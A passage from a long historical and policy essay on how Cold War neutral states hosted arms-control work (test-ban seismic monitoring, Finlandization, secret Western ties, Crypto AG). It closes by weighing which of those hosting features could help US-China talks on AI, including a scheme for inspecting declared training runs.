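Norwegian scientists had already developed a solution. They covered the map with a grid and calculated when waves from each point would reach each station. If enough stations had detected signals at those times, the program recorded an event at that point. An American contractor extended the method to the whole world for the third test.

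The United States hosted the single data centre and paid most of its costs, which Ringdal and colleagues put at about $30 million a year for a staff of about 50. Scientists from other countries worked there too. The centre was already issuing daily lists of events in 1995, while governments in Geneva were still negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. By the end of the test it had published more than 99,000 events.

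### What passed into the treaty

The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. Its monitoring system uses the Group's main design choices: a single data centre, now in Vienna, and a network of primary stations that report continuously, backed by auxiliary stations that send data on request. The United States gave the Vienna centre the software from Arlington, and many of the Group's members later worked for the new organisation or represented their countries there.

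The plan includes 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations. Finland's array at Sysmä is a primary station and Sweden's at Hagfors is auxiliary, according to Mykkeltveit (2012). The system also monitors radioactive particles and gases, underwater sound and low-frequency sound in the air, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 25 and Beyond*. Ringdal (1996) considered seismic monitoring the most developed of the four technologies, largely because of the Group.

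The treaty also follows Dahlman's 1971 proposal by leaving member states to decide whether an event was a violation, while the staff in Vienna collect and analyse data. The staff's role is weaker than the one the eight non-aligned states had planned for their commission in 1962. This arrangement spares international officials from accusing a nuclear power, but a small country has to find its own experts to interpret the evidence.

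### The Six-Nation offer

In October 1985 the leaders of Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania asked Reagan and Gorbachev to stop nuclear tests for twelve months. If verification was the obstacle, they were ready to help arrange it through third parties, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1985). The Soviet Union had already stopped testing that August and was pressing the Americans to do the same. The six were outside the American-Soviet negotiations, though they could not speak as a neutral bloc because Greece was a NATO member.

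Reagan continued testing, but in March 1986 he invited Soviet scientists to Nevada to examine CORRTEX, an American method for measuring the yield of an explosion from close to the site. If Moscow accepted effective verification of this kind, he would move towards ratifying the 1974 limit of 150 kilotons and a related treaty on peaceful explosions, according to a statement in the Reagan Library (1986). The six wanted to verify that no tests took place, but Reagan's offer covered only the size of tests.

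Time pointed out that instruments outside the Soviet Union could already detect most underground explosions, so a test ban did not depend on inspections. The United States was also using tests to develop an X-ray weapon for the Strategic Defense Initiative. The six had offered to solve the problem of verification, which was probably not the main obstacle to a ban.

The superpowers also did not need third parties when they wanted to verify something. In July 1986 a private team led by the American scientist Thomas Cochran began installing seismic equipment at a Soviet test site, and Soviet scientists planned to do the same in Nevada, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*. The six leaders met again that August at Ixtapa, Mexico, as the United Nations' *Declaración de México* (1986) records. According to NZPA-Reuter's *Disarmament call*, they proposed in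 Stockholm in January 1988 that the United Nations monitor a test ban, and the Swedish prime minister, Ingvar Carlsson, said it could do so fairly. Later that year American and Soviet teams measured explosions at each other's test sites instead.

These measurements helped end the argument over Soviet yields. Norwegian seismologists had found that Lg waves gave more reliable yield estimates for the Soviet site than the usual body waves. Their estimate for the 1988 Soviet explosion was consistent with the 150-kiloton limit.

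### Did the science change policy?

The superpowers' wish to keep testing was a greater obstacle to a ban than poor detection. In 1969 experts judged tests of 10 kilotons easy to detect anywhere, but in 1974 the superpowers set their limit at 150 kilotons because they wanted to go on testing large weapons. In 1992 an expert study for the Norwegian government examined the main arguments for further tests, which included developing new warheads, keeping old ones safe and reliable, and maintaining expertise, none of which depended on how well tests could be detected.

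Political change also came before the Group's most important scientific advances. The experts had described the exchange of full recordings in 1978 but could not test it on a large scale until after the Soviet Union changed its position in 1986. The nuclear powers waited until 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, to begin negotiating the treaty.

The Group's preparation made a difference once test-ban negotiations began in 1994. Negotiators finished the treaty in less than three years, with a monitoring system already running. If they had started designing that system only then, they might have missed their opportunity, since the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. The Group could prepare for so long because its work did not depend on progress in the test-ban talks and because governments kept renewing its mandate.

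Sweden supplied the proposal, the chairmen and one of the data centres. Much of the best equipment and software came from Norway and the United States, so neutral states did not do the science alone. The Swedish chairmen probably mattered most before 1986, because Soviet experts would then have had more reason to distrust a group under American leadership.

The treaty has not entered into force because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so. The monitoring system is already operating and detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017. But on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty takes effect, so no state has yet had to decide whether to let the treaty's inspectors examine a suspicious event, the question that divided the blocs in 1962.

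## Were the hosts impartial? Finlandization and secret ties to the West

Soviet scientists worked for years under the Swedish chairmen of the Group of Scientific Experts. During the same decades Sweden was secretly preparing to receive military help from NATO countries. In Finland Urho Kekkonen, president from 1956 to 1982, regularly met officers of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service. Facts like these support a general argument against the neutral hosts:

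1. A host or mediator is useful to two rivals only if it is impartial.
2. The neutral hosts of the Cold War were not impartial.
3. Their usefulness was therefore an illusion.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Historians can check one of them, that the hosts were partial, against the records. The other, that rivals need an impartial host, depends on what the rivals use the host for.

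### The Finnish treaty of 1948

Finland signed its peace treaty with the Soviet Union in 1947, and a year later Stalin demanded a second treaty, on mutual assistance. The Soviets modeled it on their treaties with Hungary and Romania, which required those countries to consult Moscow on political questions at any time and to join automatically in a war. According to Ekedahl, President Juho Paasikivi rejected this model and proposed a much narrower treaty.

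The treaty the two governments signed applied only if Germany, or a state allied with Germany, attacked Finland or attacked the Soviet Union through Finland. Finland would then fight within its own borders, with Soviet help if both governments agreed it was needed. The preamble acknowledged Finland's wish to stay out of great-power conflicts.

Kimmo Rentola, writing in Aunesluoma and Kettunen's *The Cold War and the Politics of History* (2008), explains why Stalin settled for less. Kekkonen, then a leading Agrarian politician, told Soviet intelligence officers how far the Finns could go and warned that harsher terms might bring anti-Soviet forces to power. Moscow had also learned that Finnish generals expected they would have to side with the Soviets in a world war.

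The treaty was more compatible with neutrality than its critics assumed. The convention of 1907 already required a neutral state to stop foreign armies from crossing its territory. But the treaty named only Western attackers, and Finland had no similar arrangement with the West against a Soviet attack. The historians Holmila and Ahonen explain in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* that Finnish officers planned to resist an attack from any direction. The treaty's text was public, so Western governments could judge the imbalance.

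### The crises of 1958 and 1961

In 1958 the Finnish Social Democrat Karl-August Fagerholm formed a coalition of five parties, including the Conservatives but not the Communists. Soviet leaders had disliked the Social Democrats since the war, when the party strongly supported the fight against the Soviet Union. Moscow withdrew its ambassador, stopped deliveries of crude oil and delayed trade agreements. Trade between the two countries fell by 20 per cent, and the government resigned before the end of the year.

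According to Ekedahl, the Soviets had a virtual veto over Finnish governments from this crisis onward. In 1970, for example, Finnish voters moved clearly to the right, but the Soviets indicated that they did not want a different coalition, and the same parties formed the next government.

Holmila and Ahonen put much of the blame on Kekkonen. Around 1950 Paasikivi had kept a Social Democratic government in office despite constant Soviet criticism, but Kekkonen gave way quickly in 1958. He also disliked Fagerholm's government himself.

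On 30 October 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet government sent Finland a note proposing consultations under their 1948 treaty, claiming that West Germany and its allies threatened both countries. If the Finns had agreed to talks, they would have endorsed this claim and given up their main argument for being neutral. An open refusal would have meant a confrontation, so they left the note unanswered and sent their foreign minister, Ahti Karjalainen, to Moscow.

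Gromyko told him that the Soviet Union could not ignore a group of Finnish parties challenging Finland's foreign policy. He meant the coalition behind Olavi Honka, Kekkonen's opponent in the coming presidential election. In November Kekkonen met Khrushchev in Novosibirsk, in Siberia. Honka withdrew while they were there, and Khrushchev agreed to postpone the consultations.

Finnish diplomats presented the outcome as a success. Max Jakobson argued in an authorised history that consultations could now begin only if Finland also saw a threat, and that Khrushchev had left the initiative to Finland. A Soviet news agency rejected this interpretation of the treaty in 1969. Finnish voters had still lost the main challenger to their president.

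Some historians doubt that the danger was real. Hannu Rautkallio argues that Kekkonen himself asked for the Soviet note so that he could appear to rescue the country, while Kekkonen's biographer Juhani Suomi defends him. If Rautkallio is right, the episode is weaker evidence of Soviet coercion but reflects worse on Kekkonen, who would have used a foreign power to win an election.

### Kekkonen and the KGB

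Kekkonen's contacts with Soviet intelligence began in 1944 and lasted until he left politics. He recorded hundreds of these conversations in his diaries, including eleven in 1958 with the head of the KGB's Helsinki station. Historians disagree widely about him, and *All of the President's Historians* (Lavery, 2003) is about their debate.

The KGB helped Kekkonen become president. Shortly before the 1956 election, official Soviet policy still favoured another term for Paasikivi, who was 85. According to Rentola, Kekkonen and his adviser Kustaa Vilkuna persuaded their KGB contacts that Kekkonen could win if Moscow told the Finnish Communists exactly how to vote. Khrushchev approved the plan, and Kekkonen won by the smallest possible margin.

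A Soviet intelligence official then told Vilkuna that the Agrarians should take over the interior ministry, which supervised the security police. The Agrarians did so after the crisis of 1958 and kept the ministry for eight years. The security police kept watching the KGB, but more discreetly. They sometimes followed a Soviet officer to a meeting and found he was seeing the president.

Kekkonen also used the KGB for his own purposes. He obtained Soviet consent to Finland's trade agreements with Western Europe through KGB officers, who were more flexible than Soviet diplomats. He used the same contacts to restrain the Finnish Communists. Around 1970 he wrote memoranda about his own supposed thinking, and Vilkuna, whom the KGB listed as an agent, passed them to the KGB. To Moscow, they looked like secret information about Kekkonen.

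Western governments found out about these contacts early. In December 1961 Anatoli Golitsyn, a KGB officer in Helsinki, defected to the CIA and named Finnish politicians whom the KGB considered useful. American officials discussed his information with Kekkonen, who listened calmly and did not dispute it. In 1963 a British intelligence officer, Rex Bosley, told Kekkonen that Golitsyn had named him too. Bosley added that the West considered Kekkonen mysterious and close to Khrushchev, but not a Soviet agent.

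Kekkonen was relieved. He wondered in his diary how to let Moscow know that the West suspected him, since this would strengthen his position there. Bosley himself visited regularly, with more than twenty meetings by the mid-1960s.

Rentola thinks Golitsyn's information led Western governments to treat Kekkonen better, because they feared driving him completely to the Soviet side. The United States asked the Swedish prime minister, Tage Erlander, to pay him more friendly attention. American leaders therefore knew a good deal about Kekkonen's Soviet contacts when they agreed eight years later to open SALT in Helsinki, despite their doubts about the city.

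### Silence at home

The Finnish government did not condemn the Soviet invasions of Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan. The 1947 peace treaty required Finland to ban organisations that spread anti-Soviet propaganda, but no law stopped newspapers from criticising the Soviet Union. Editors censored themselves, often after hints from Finnish officials or reminders from Soviet ones.

In the 1970s a leading Helsinki publisher decided not to publish a Finnish translation of *The Gulag Archipelago*, Alexander Solzhenitsyn's account of the Soviet prison camps. The same firm had published another of his books about the camps in 1963. The pressure to keep quiet had therefore grown, even though the danger of war had probably receded.

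Schoolbooks changed as well. Sirkka Ahonen, who wrote some of them, describes in Aunesluoma and Kettunen how the National Board of Education reviewed every textbook and expected politeness towards the Soviet Union. Publishers accepted its recommendations because disputes delayed sales. One textbook she examines praised Soviet technology but did not mention civil rights or discuss the problems of collective farms. Janne Holmén later compared Nordic textbooks and found the charge of Finlandization justified.

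Public opinion limited this. Educators in the municipality of Pirkkala drafted a history course largely translated from a Soviet textbook, but the authorities abandoned it after a debate in the newspapers and questions in parliament.

Kekkonen's power grew at the same time. In 1973 parliament extended his term without an election, and his supporters portrayed the members who objected as right-wing extremists. Holmila and Ahonen think foreign observers overestimated Moscow's part in this and underestimated Kekkonen's. He had made himself the guarantor of good relations with the Soviet Union, so criticism of him could look like a threat to national security.

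### Where the word came from

Finlandization is a pejorative term for a small state's habit of keeping its independence by deferring to a powerful neighbour. Lawfare traces the term to Karl Gruber, the Austrian foreign minister who later lobbied for the IAEA. In the 1950s he compared Austria with Finland and thought Austria was better off because the Western powers occupied it alongside the Soviet Union. In *The Myth of 'Finlandisation'*, Singleton names the Berlin professor Richard Löwenthal as one of the first academics to use the word, in a December 1962 article.

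"Finlandization" became a slogan in West Germany, where journalists and academics used it in the 1960s when discussing what might happen if American troops left, according to *Finlandization* (Aunesluoma 2022). In 1972 the conservative politician Franz Josef Strauss held up Finland as a warning against Willy Brandt's policy of improving relations with the communist states.

Holmila and Ahonen argue that the word "Finlandization" expressed West German fears more than Finnish conditions. That is a good reason not to rely on it as a description. But whatever Strauss's motives for making the charge, Finland did defer to the Soviet Union, and much of the evidence is in the Finns' own records.

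### How far Finnish deference went

Some of Kekkonen's foreign policy clearly favoured Moscow. In 1963 he proposed that the Nordic countries promise never to make nuclear weapons or allow them on their territory. He had not consulted the other countries, which all opposed the plan. They would have given up a possible defence, while the Soviet Union kept its own weapons nearby. In 1965 he criticised a Western plan for a shared nuclear force, which the Soviets also opposed.

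But Finland refused Soviet requests when it considered them dangerous. In 1974 and again in 1978, the Soviet Union pressed for closer military ties and joint exercises, and the Finns declined. Their commander, Lauri Sutela, sometimes kept President Kekkonen uninformed because he feared Kekkonen would weaken. Kekkonen had dismissed an earlier commander who was more accommodating towards Moscow, apparently for approaching the Soviets behind the president's back.

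Kekkonen could also make Moscow back down. In 1970 a new Soviet ambassador, Aleksei Belyakov, tried to push Finnish politics to the left and encouraged Communist opposition to the president's wage and price policy. When Kekkonen complained, a senior Soviet diplomat hurried to Helsinki to calm him, and Moscow recalled Belyakov after seven months.

Ekedahl concluded that Soviet influence in Finland was mostly a power to block. Moscow could keep a party or politician out of the Finnish government but could rarely choose who got in, and it had little influence on ordinary legislation. The Finns kept Communists out of the ministries and posts that controlled defence and internal security. No Soviet troops remained in Finland after 1956.

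The Soviet Union also had reservations about Finnish neutrality. In 1971 it blocked Jakobson's candidacy for secretary-general of the United Nations, and Kurt Waldheim of neutral Austria got the post. Ekedahl suspected that Soviet leaders did not want to strengthen Finland's reputation for neutrality. If they had seen Finland simply as a tool, they would probably have welcomed a Finn in the post.

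Finnish historians have both defended and criticised the policy. Holmila and Ahonen consider it fairly successful abroad, because it gave Finland stability and access to Western markets, but disastrous for political life at home. They also argue that the Finns rarely tested how much the Soviet Union would tolerate. When Finland signed its trade agreement with the European Community in 1973, it balanced this with an agreement with the Soviet bloc's economic organisation. They doubt that much would have happened without the second agreement.

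This may be right, but successful refusals are weak evidence that other refusals would have been safe. Finnish leaders chose carefully where to resist and could not know how Moscow would respond. The oil embargo of 1958 had shown that displeasing Moscow could hurt Finland.

Finland was not impartial. It took more care to avoid offending the Soviet Union than the United States, and its leaders limited public debate to protect relations with Moscow. It was more even-handed as a host, for example in inviting the United States and Canada to the European security conference and in dealing with the two German states.

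### What the other neutrals concealed

Finland's treaty and its two crises were public, but most of the ties that Sweden, Switzerland and Austria had to the West became widely known only after the Cold War.

In 1994 a Swedish government commission reported that from 1949 the country had prepared to receive Western help if the Soviet Union attacked. Officers arranged communications with Norway and Denmark, both NATO members, and planned for cooperation between air forces. Sweden also exchanged intelligence with the United States and Britain. These preparations did not bind Sweden to fight for NATO, but they would have been hard to reconcile with its declared neutrality if they had become public.

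The Soviet Union probably knew part of this. In 1952 its fighters shot down a Swedish aircraft that was collecting radio and radar signals over the Baltic. Stig Wennerström, a Swedish air force colonel, also spied for Moscow until his arrest in 1963. Ordinary Swedes knew less. Their government's public criticism of the United States over Vietnam concealed a good deal of military cooperation.

The Western allies kept a common list of strategic goods that they would not sell to the Soviet bloc. In July 1951 Switzerland informally agreed with the United States to restrict its own exports of these goods. It did not join the committee that managed the embargo, and it continued to present its trade policy as independent. American officials had considerable leverage because Swiss industry needed American materials and machines.

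In the early 1950s, while Austria was still under occupation, the CIA buried weapons there for resistance fighters to use if the Soviet Union invaded. The weapons stayed in the ground after Austria declared neutrality in 1955, and the American government did not give Vienna a list of 79 sites until 1996. The caches are little evidence of Austrian intentions in later decades. But they show that the United States could compromise a neutral state without its government's knowledge, because Austrian denials would have sounded false if Soviet agents had found the weapons in 1960.

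| Tie | Who knew at the time | When it became widely known |
|---|---|---|
| Kekkonen's KGB contacts, 1944–1981 | Soviet leaders and Finnish security police; American and British intelligence from the early 1960s | Mainly in the 1990s and 2000s |
| Swedish preparations for Western help, from 1949 | A small circle in Sweden and NATO countries; Moscow probably in part | 1994 |
| Swiss export restrictions, from 1951 | Swiss and American officials | 1980s, through historical research |
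| American arms caches in Austria, from the early 1950s | American intelligence | 1996 |
| CIA and West German ownership of Crypto AG, from 1970 | The two intelligence services and a few insiders; Swiss intelligence from 1993 | 2020 |

### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, a company in the Swiss canton of Zug, sold cipher machines to governments around the world. In 1970 the CIA and the West German intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought it. The agencies had it build weakened versions of the machines so that they could read the messages. The BND sold its share in 1993, and the CIA remained an owner until the company's liquidation in 2018.

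Customers trusted Crypto AG partly because it was Swiss. A government that distrusted American or Soviet equipment could believe that a firm in a neutral country had no reason to spy on it. Iran, Egypt, Argentina and Yugoslavia bought the company's encryption machines, but the Soviet Union did not.

During the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979 to 1981, Algeria, a non-aligned state, mediated between the United States and Iran. Bobby Ray Inman, who directed the US National Security Agency at the time, later said that both the Algerians and the Iranians were using Crypto machines. The Americans could therefore read the messages of both Iran and the mediator. Swissinfo reports that intercepted information changed the course of the crisis. Switzerland began representing American interests in Tehran during the same crisis, a role that required Iran's trust.

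After journalists exposed Crypto AG's ownership in February 2020, a committee of the Swiss parliament investigated for nine months. According to Swissinfo, it found that Swiss foreign intelligence had known since 1993 who was behind the company. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), which translates the findings, says that the service used this knowledge to decrypt foreign messages and did not tell the responsible minister. According to The Local (2020), the government learned of the arrangement only in late 2019, but parliament still held it partly responsible because the firm had exported vulnerable machines for years.

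These findings do not prove that the Swiss government took part in the operation during the Cold War. The 1993 date falls after the Soviet Union collapsed. Switzerland did benefit later, and Philippe Bauer, a committee member, called the intercepts a service to the country. He was thinking especially of an affair in which Libya held Swiss hostages.

### Acceptable without being impartial

It is therefore largely true that the hosts were partial, although their leanings differed and some did not know everything that happened on their territory. The premise that a host must be impartial to be useful is weaker.

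Helsinki is the clearest counterexample. In August 1972 the CIA circulated Ekedahl's study, which described the Soviet veto over Finnish governments. Three months later American and West European delegates came to Helsinki to prepare the CSCE. They knew that Finland deferred to the Soviet Union and still found the city useful. Soviet leaders likewise accepted Geneva and Vienna, although the Swiss and Austrian governments openly preferred Western democracy.

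A host only has to be acceptable to both rivals. They may accept it because they trust it, or because they know its faults and can protect themselves. Suppose Arland meets Borland in Cavia, knowing that Cavia depends on Borland for its oil. Arland can bring its own interpreters, hold sensitive discussions in its embassy and have its lawyers check any Cavian draft for wording that favours Borland. It may still prefer Cavia to Borland's capital. If Cavia has hidden the dependence, Arland agrees to come under a false impression and may skip these precautions.

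A host's known leaning did little harm to SALT because the delegations worked in their own embassies and expected spies. Soviet diplomats could also see the Western slant of some N+N drafts and reject the passages they disliked. Even a hidden leaning may do limited damage when delegations expect spying. The Swiss tapped Soviet telephones at the 1955 Geneva summit, but a delegation that assumes any foreign line is unsafe will say little on it.

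Sweden's secret ties to the West are harder to judge. Soviet leaders might have objected to Stockholm as the site of the 1984 conference on military security if they had known all of Sweden's plans. But the plans concerned what Sweden would do after a Soviet attack, and did not affect how it arranged a conference or processed seismic data. Other governments could compare Swedish measurements with their own, but had no similar way to check what Sweden would do in a war. The secrecy therefore mattered more for Sweden's promise of neutrality than for its work as a host.

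The reply is harder to defend in the case of Crypto AG, because the precautions themselves came from the neutral country. Governments bought the company's machines to protect their messages from spies, and few had experts who could find the weakness. These customers found the company acceptable for decades, so if acceptability were all that mattered, nothing would have been wrong with it until 2020.

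Acceptability is a good reason to use a host or a supplier only when the parties know its leaning, or can check its work well enough that a hidden leaning would not hurt them. Crypto AG's customers did not know its leaning and could not check its work that well. The two superpowers could largely avoid this risk because they made their own cipher machines, but smaller states had to trust machines made by others. For example, American intelligence may have been able to read some of Yugoslavia's diplomatic messages when it hosted the CSCE in Belgrade.

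The original argument fails even with this condition added. Some neutral services relied on deception, but SALT, the summits and the Final Act did not depend on anyone believing that the hosts had no preferences.

### NATO members and a Swiss vote

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 led two of the four states, Finland and Sweden, to abandon neutrality. They applied to NATO together that May. Finland joined in April 2023 and Sweden in March 2024, after long objections from Turkey and Hungary. Sweden's earlier policy had already allowed for Western help in a war, but membership gave it a guarantee of that help and an obligation to defend other members.

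The change was larger for Finland. Holmila and Ahonen attribute the overwhelming support for NATO to Russian conduct and to a generational shift away from the habits of the Kekkonen years. In 2014 Henry Kissinger and Zbigniew Brzezinski had recommended the Finnish model to Ukraine. Lawfare objected to such advice, arguing that Finns had to subordinate their politics to an authoritarian neighbour to keep their independence.

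Austria, Switzerland and Malta remain neutral. As European Union members, Austria and Malta apply its sanctions against Russia, and Switzerland adopted the same sanctions within days of the invasion. The Swiss government maintains that this is compatible with neutrality, and its *Neutrality Initiative* presents sanctions as a way of supporting the international order. The law of neutrality restricts military support but not trade in general.

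In August 2022 Russia refused to let Switzerland represent Ukrainian interests in Moscow, saying that Switzerland was no longer neutral. Ukraine had wanted the arrangement. Western governments complained that Switzerland would not let them pass Swiss-made ammunition on to Ukraine.

The dispute reached Swiss voters as a popular initiative backed by the Swiss People's Party and the group Pro Switzerland. The initiative would have written "perpetual and armed" neutrality into the constitution and allowed only sanctions adopted by the United Nations. Switzerland could have cooperated with military alliances only if another state attacked it or, as the FDFA notes, was preparing to do so. According to Swissinfo, the upper house of parliament at first favoured a milder article that would have added armed neutrality to the constitution without limiting sanctions.

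Voters rejected the initiative on 27 September 2026. Foreign minister Ignazio Cassis said this was not a vote against neutrality and that existing practice could continue. The government can therefore keep joining sanctions, but Russia and other states will decide whether to accept Switzerland as a host.

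## Which features of neutral hosting could apply to AI

The United States and China, which have the world's most capable AI systems, held their first official talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest. Later that year, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not continue under the next American administration, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

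Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume talks. In September, during Xi's state visit to Washington, their governments announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. It is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, and China's official account had one line on the subject (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026).

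Efforts to involve more countries have made less progress with the two powers. Neither signed the Paris Call of 9 November, a declaration on AI safety. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked member states to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

### An agreed site

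Helsinki and Vienna suited SALT because both superpowers wanted long negotiations and neither was keen to hold them in the other's capital. American and Chinese leaders are currently willing to meet in each other's countries. They did so three times between May and November 2026 and expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that their officials held the first AI talks of Trump's second term as part of trade consultations in the United States. *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) records that the September consultations opened at JPMorgan Chase's Manhattan headquarters.

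If rivals can talk directly, they may not need a host. An incident channel in particular should be direct, because a third government would slow warnings and could read them. Meeting at a neutral site also did not keep the Geneva dialogue between the United States and China going. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing finds it remarkable that the two countries then went more than two years without official AI talks.

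This objection holds while relations are good, but they may worsen. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. As long as AI is one item in a round of trade consultations, a quarrel over chips or tariffs could stop the AI talks too. The two governments could agree now on a site in a third country to use if visits become difficult. Their trade negotiators used such sites in 2025, when tariffs briefly exceeded 100 per cent, meeting in Geneva, London, Stockholm, Madrid and Kuala Lumpur. Three of those cities are in NATO countries, so China evidently did not insist on neutral ground.

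Unlike summits, technical talks need company engineers, who normally lack the immunity that diplomats have abroad. An American AI engineer who takes a laptop to Beijing could be searched, questioned or arrested, and so could a Chinese engineer in New York. A third country could give engineers the same protection as the officials they accompany, much as Austria protects people on IAEA business. A neutral site would therefore have practical advantages for technical talks even while the two countries' leaders were visiting each other.

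### A permanent seat

The IAEA could settle in Vienna because both superpowers wanted the agency to exist and could accept the same host. The United States and China do not agree that there should be an international AI agency. A Chinese spokesperson said in September that China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology.

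China has proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, and a rival idea, an American-led coalition to shape AI rules, came up at a recent meeting of the G7, a group of rich democracies. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want both kept separate from the US-China dialogue. If each power builds an organisation around its own partners, a neutral city cannot unite the two organisations by offering a venue.

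The two governments could still set up something smaller, with only a few staff to keep a list of contacts and a record of agreed definitions. The ABM Treaty's commission, which met in Geneva, handled compliance questions without becoming an agency. A small secretariat might have helped in 2025, when the channel disappeared along with the State Department post whose holder had co-led the Geneva talks. The secretariat's files would have given new officials a starting point if they wanted to resume the talks.

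### An invitation that implies no recognition

Finland's invitation allowed Western governments to meet East German delegates without recognising East Germany. The United States and China have had full diplomatic relations since 1979, so they do not need such an arrangement for talks with each other.

A wider conference would have to deal with Taiwan, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips and which China claims as its territory. A host could invite Taiwanese chip specialists as individuals and state that their attendance implied no view of Taiwan's status. China might still refuse. Finland's wording came while West Germany was negotiating its own settlement with the East, and no similar negotiation is under way over Taiwan.

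The same device could work better for disputes over policy. Almost all of China's models are open source, so anyone can download and modify them. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would see American pressure over open models as a way to hold back its industry. American officials do not want safety talks to turn into bargaining over export controls on chips. An invitation could state that taking part does not mean accepting another country's export controls or promising to restrict open models. Each side could then attend without appearing to concede anything.

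The two governments already handle one disagreement this way. In September the White House announced that they had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese government's version of the agreement refers to AI throughout. The passages that *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes from the two texts are otherwise nearly identical, so the difference did not prevent an agreement.

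### A drafting group

The neutral and non-aligned states succeeded as drafters when each bloc wanted something it could get only in a joint document. The United States and China have so far relied on separate statements on AI, which leave many questions unresolved.

After the Shenzhen meeting, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes. In the same sentence he said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). These promises differ, because a ship's defence system that fires at an incoming missile without waiting for its crew would break the first but perhaps not the second. China's official account says only that AI should be "always under human control", which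 could also cover civilian systems.

A third party could draft one sentence with the disputed wording in square brackets: "Humans will always [be involved in] [control] [any military decision] [major military operations] made with AI." Negotiators would then know which words they still had to settle.

What the United States and China would trade is less clear. China would like better access to American chips, and some Americans want limits on Chinese AI. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, has called for agreements that constrain China's AI development and, modestly, American capabilities, but he would leave export controls out of the talks. MacCarthy and Schonander reject bargaining altogether. They want each side to share its methods and then act for its own reasons. They think this happened with the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, where the governments negotiated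 only the timing and setting of the announcement.

If the two powers follow this advice, a mediator will have no packages to assemble, but it could still help with definitions. Before the September talks, the analyst Paul Triolo predicted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* that the two sides would try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced. Definitions resemble the procedural compromises that the neutrals drafted quickly at Belgrade, because agreeing on a word commits nobody to change a policy. They become harder to agree on once a rule depends on them, for example if a definition determines which companies must report incidents.

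### A consensus rule

A consensus rule matters only in meetings of more than two governments, because any agreement between two already needs the consent of both. The rule worked in the CSCE because the major powers wanted a document that everyone would sign, and most states accepted modest wording to get one.

The first of these conditions is missing. A consensus rule would keep the United States and China from being outvoted, which might make a UN process less threatening to them, but Trump does not want the kind of global rules it might produce, and the United States could withhold its consent. The General Assembly could instead adopt a framework by majority vote, but its resolutions do not bind member states, and an American government that had voted against one would be unlikely to impose it on American companies.

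Guterres's deadline could itself cause problems, because if governments fix a date for adopting an AI framework, the last state to agree will have the kind of leverage Malta had in July 1975.

Consensus is also slow. The Madrid meeting took almost three years, and AI companies now release major new models every few months. A consensus rule would suit decisions that can wait, such as a meeting's agenda or a common method of testing. Governments should exempt urgent communication from the rule, as the CSCE did in 1989 for requests for information about human rights cases.

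### Independent technical expertise

Sweden could study Soviet nuclear tests from its Hagfors observatory because seismic waves cross borders. A training run, the weeks or months of computation in which a company produces a model, leaves far fewer signs abroad. Analysts can use satellite photographs of a data centre and its cooling equipment, along with estimates of its electricity use, to judge roughly how many chips it holds. But they cannot easily tell whether those chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A developer can also rent chips in another country. A neutral state therefore could not build a comparable observatory for training runs.

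Governments would have to cooperate to verify limits on training. They could declare their large data centres and let inspectors count the chips and compare the total with sales records. To check what the chips had been doing, inspectors would need records from the developer:

1. During training, the developer saves a copy of the model at regular intervals, together with the data used in each interval.
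2. It immediately deposits a digital fingerprint of every copy with the inspectors. The fingerprint does not disclose the model, but the developer can no longer alter the copy without being noticed.
3. Later, the inspectors choose some intervals at random, repeat the computation from one saved copy to the next, and check that the results match within a small margin.

The inspectors could check a long run by repeating a small part of it. Suppose the run has many thousands of intervals and the developer has falsified 1 per cent of them. If the inspectors repeat n intervals chosen at random, the chance that they find at least one false record is about 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63 per cent for 100 intervals and 95 per cent for 300.

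This method covers only the runs that a developer declares. A secret data centre would produce no records, so other governments would have to find it through its power supply, chip purchases, or informers. The inspectors would also handle models and data that companies guard closely. A neutral state could offer a secure building for the work, but neither Washington nor Beijing has agreed to such inspections.

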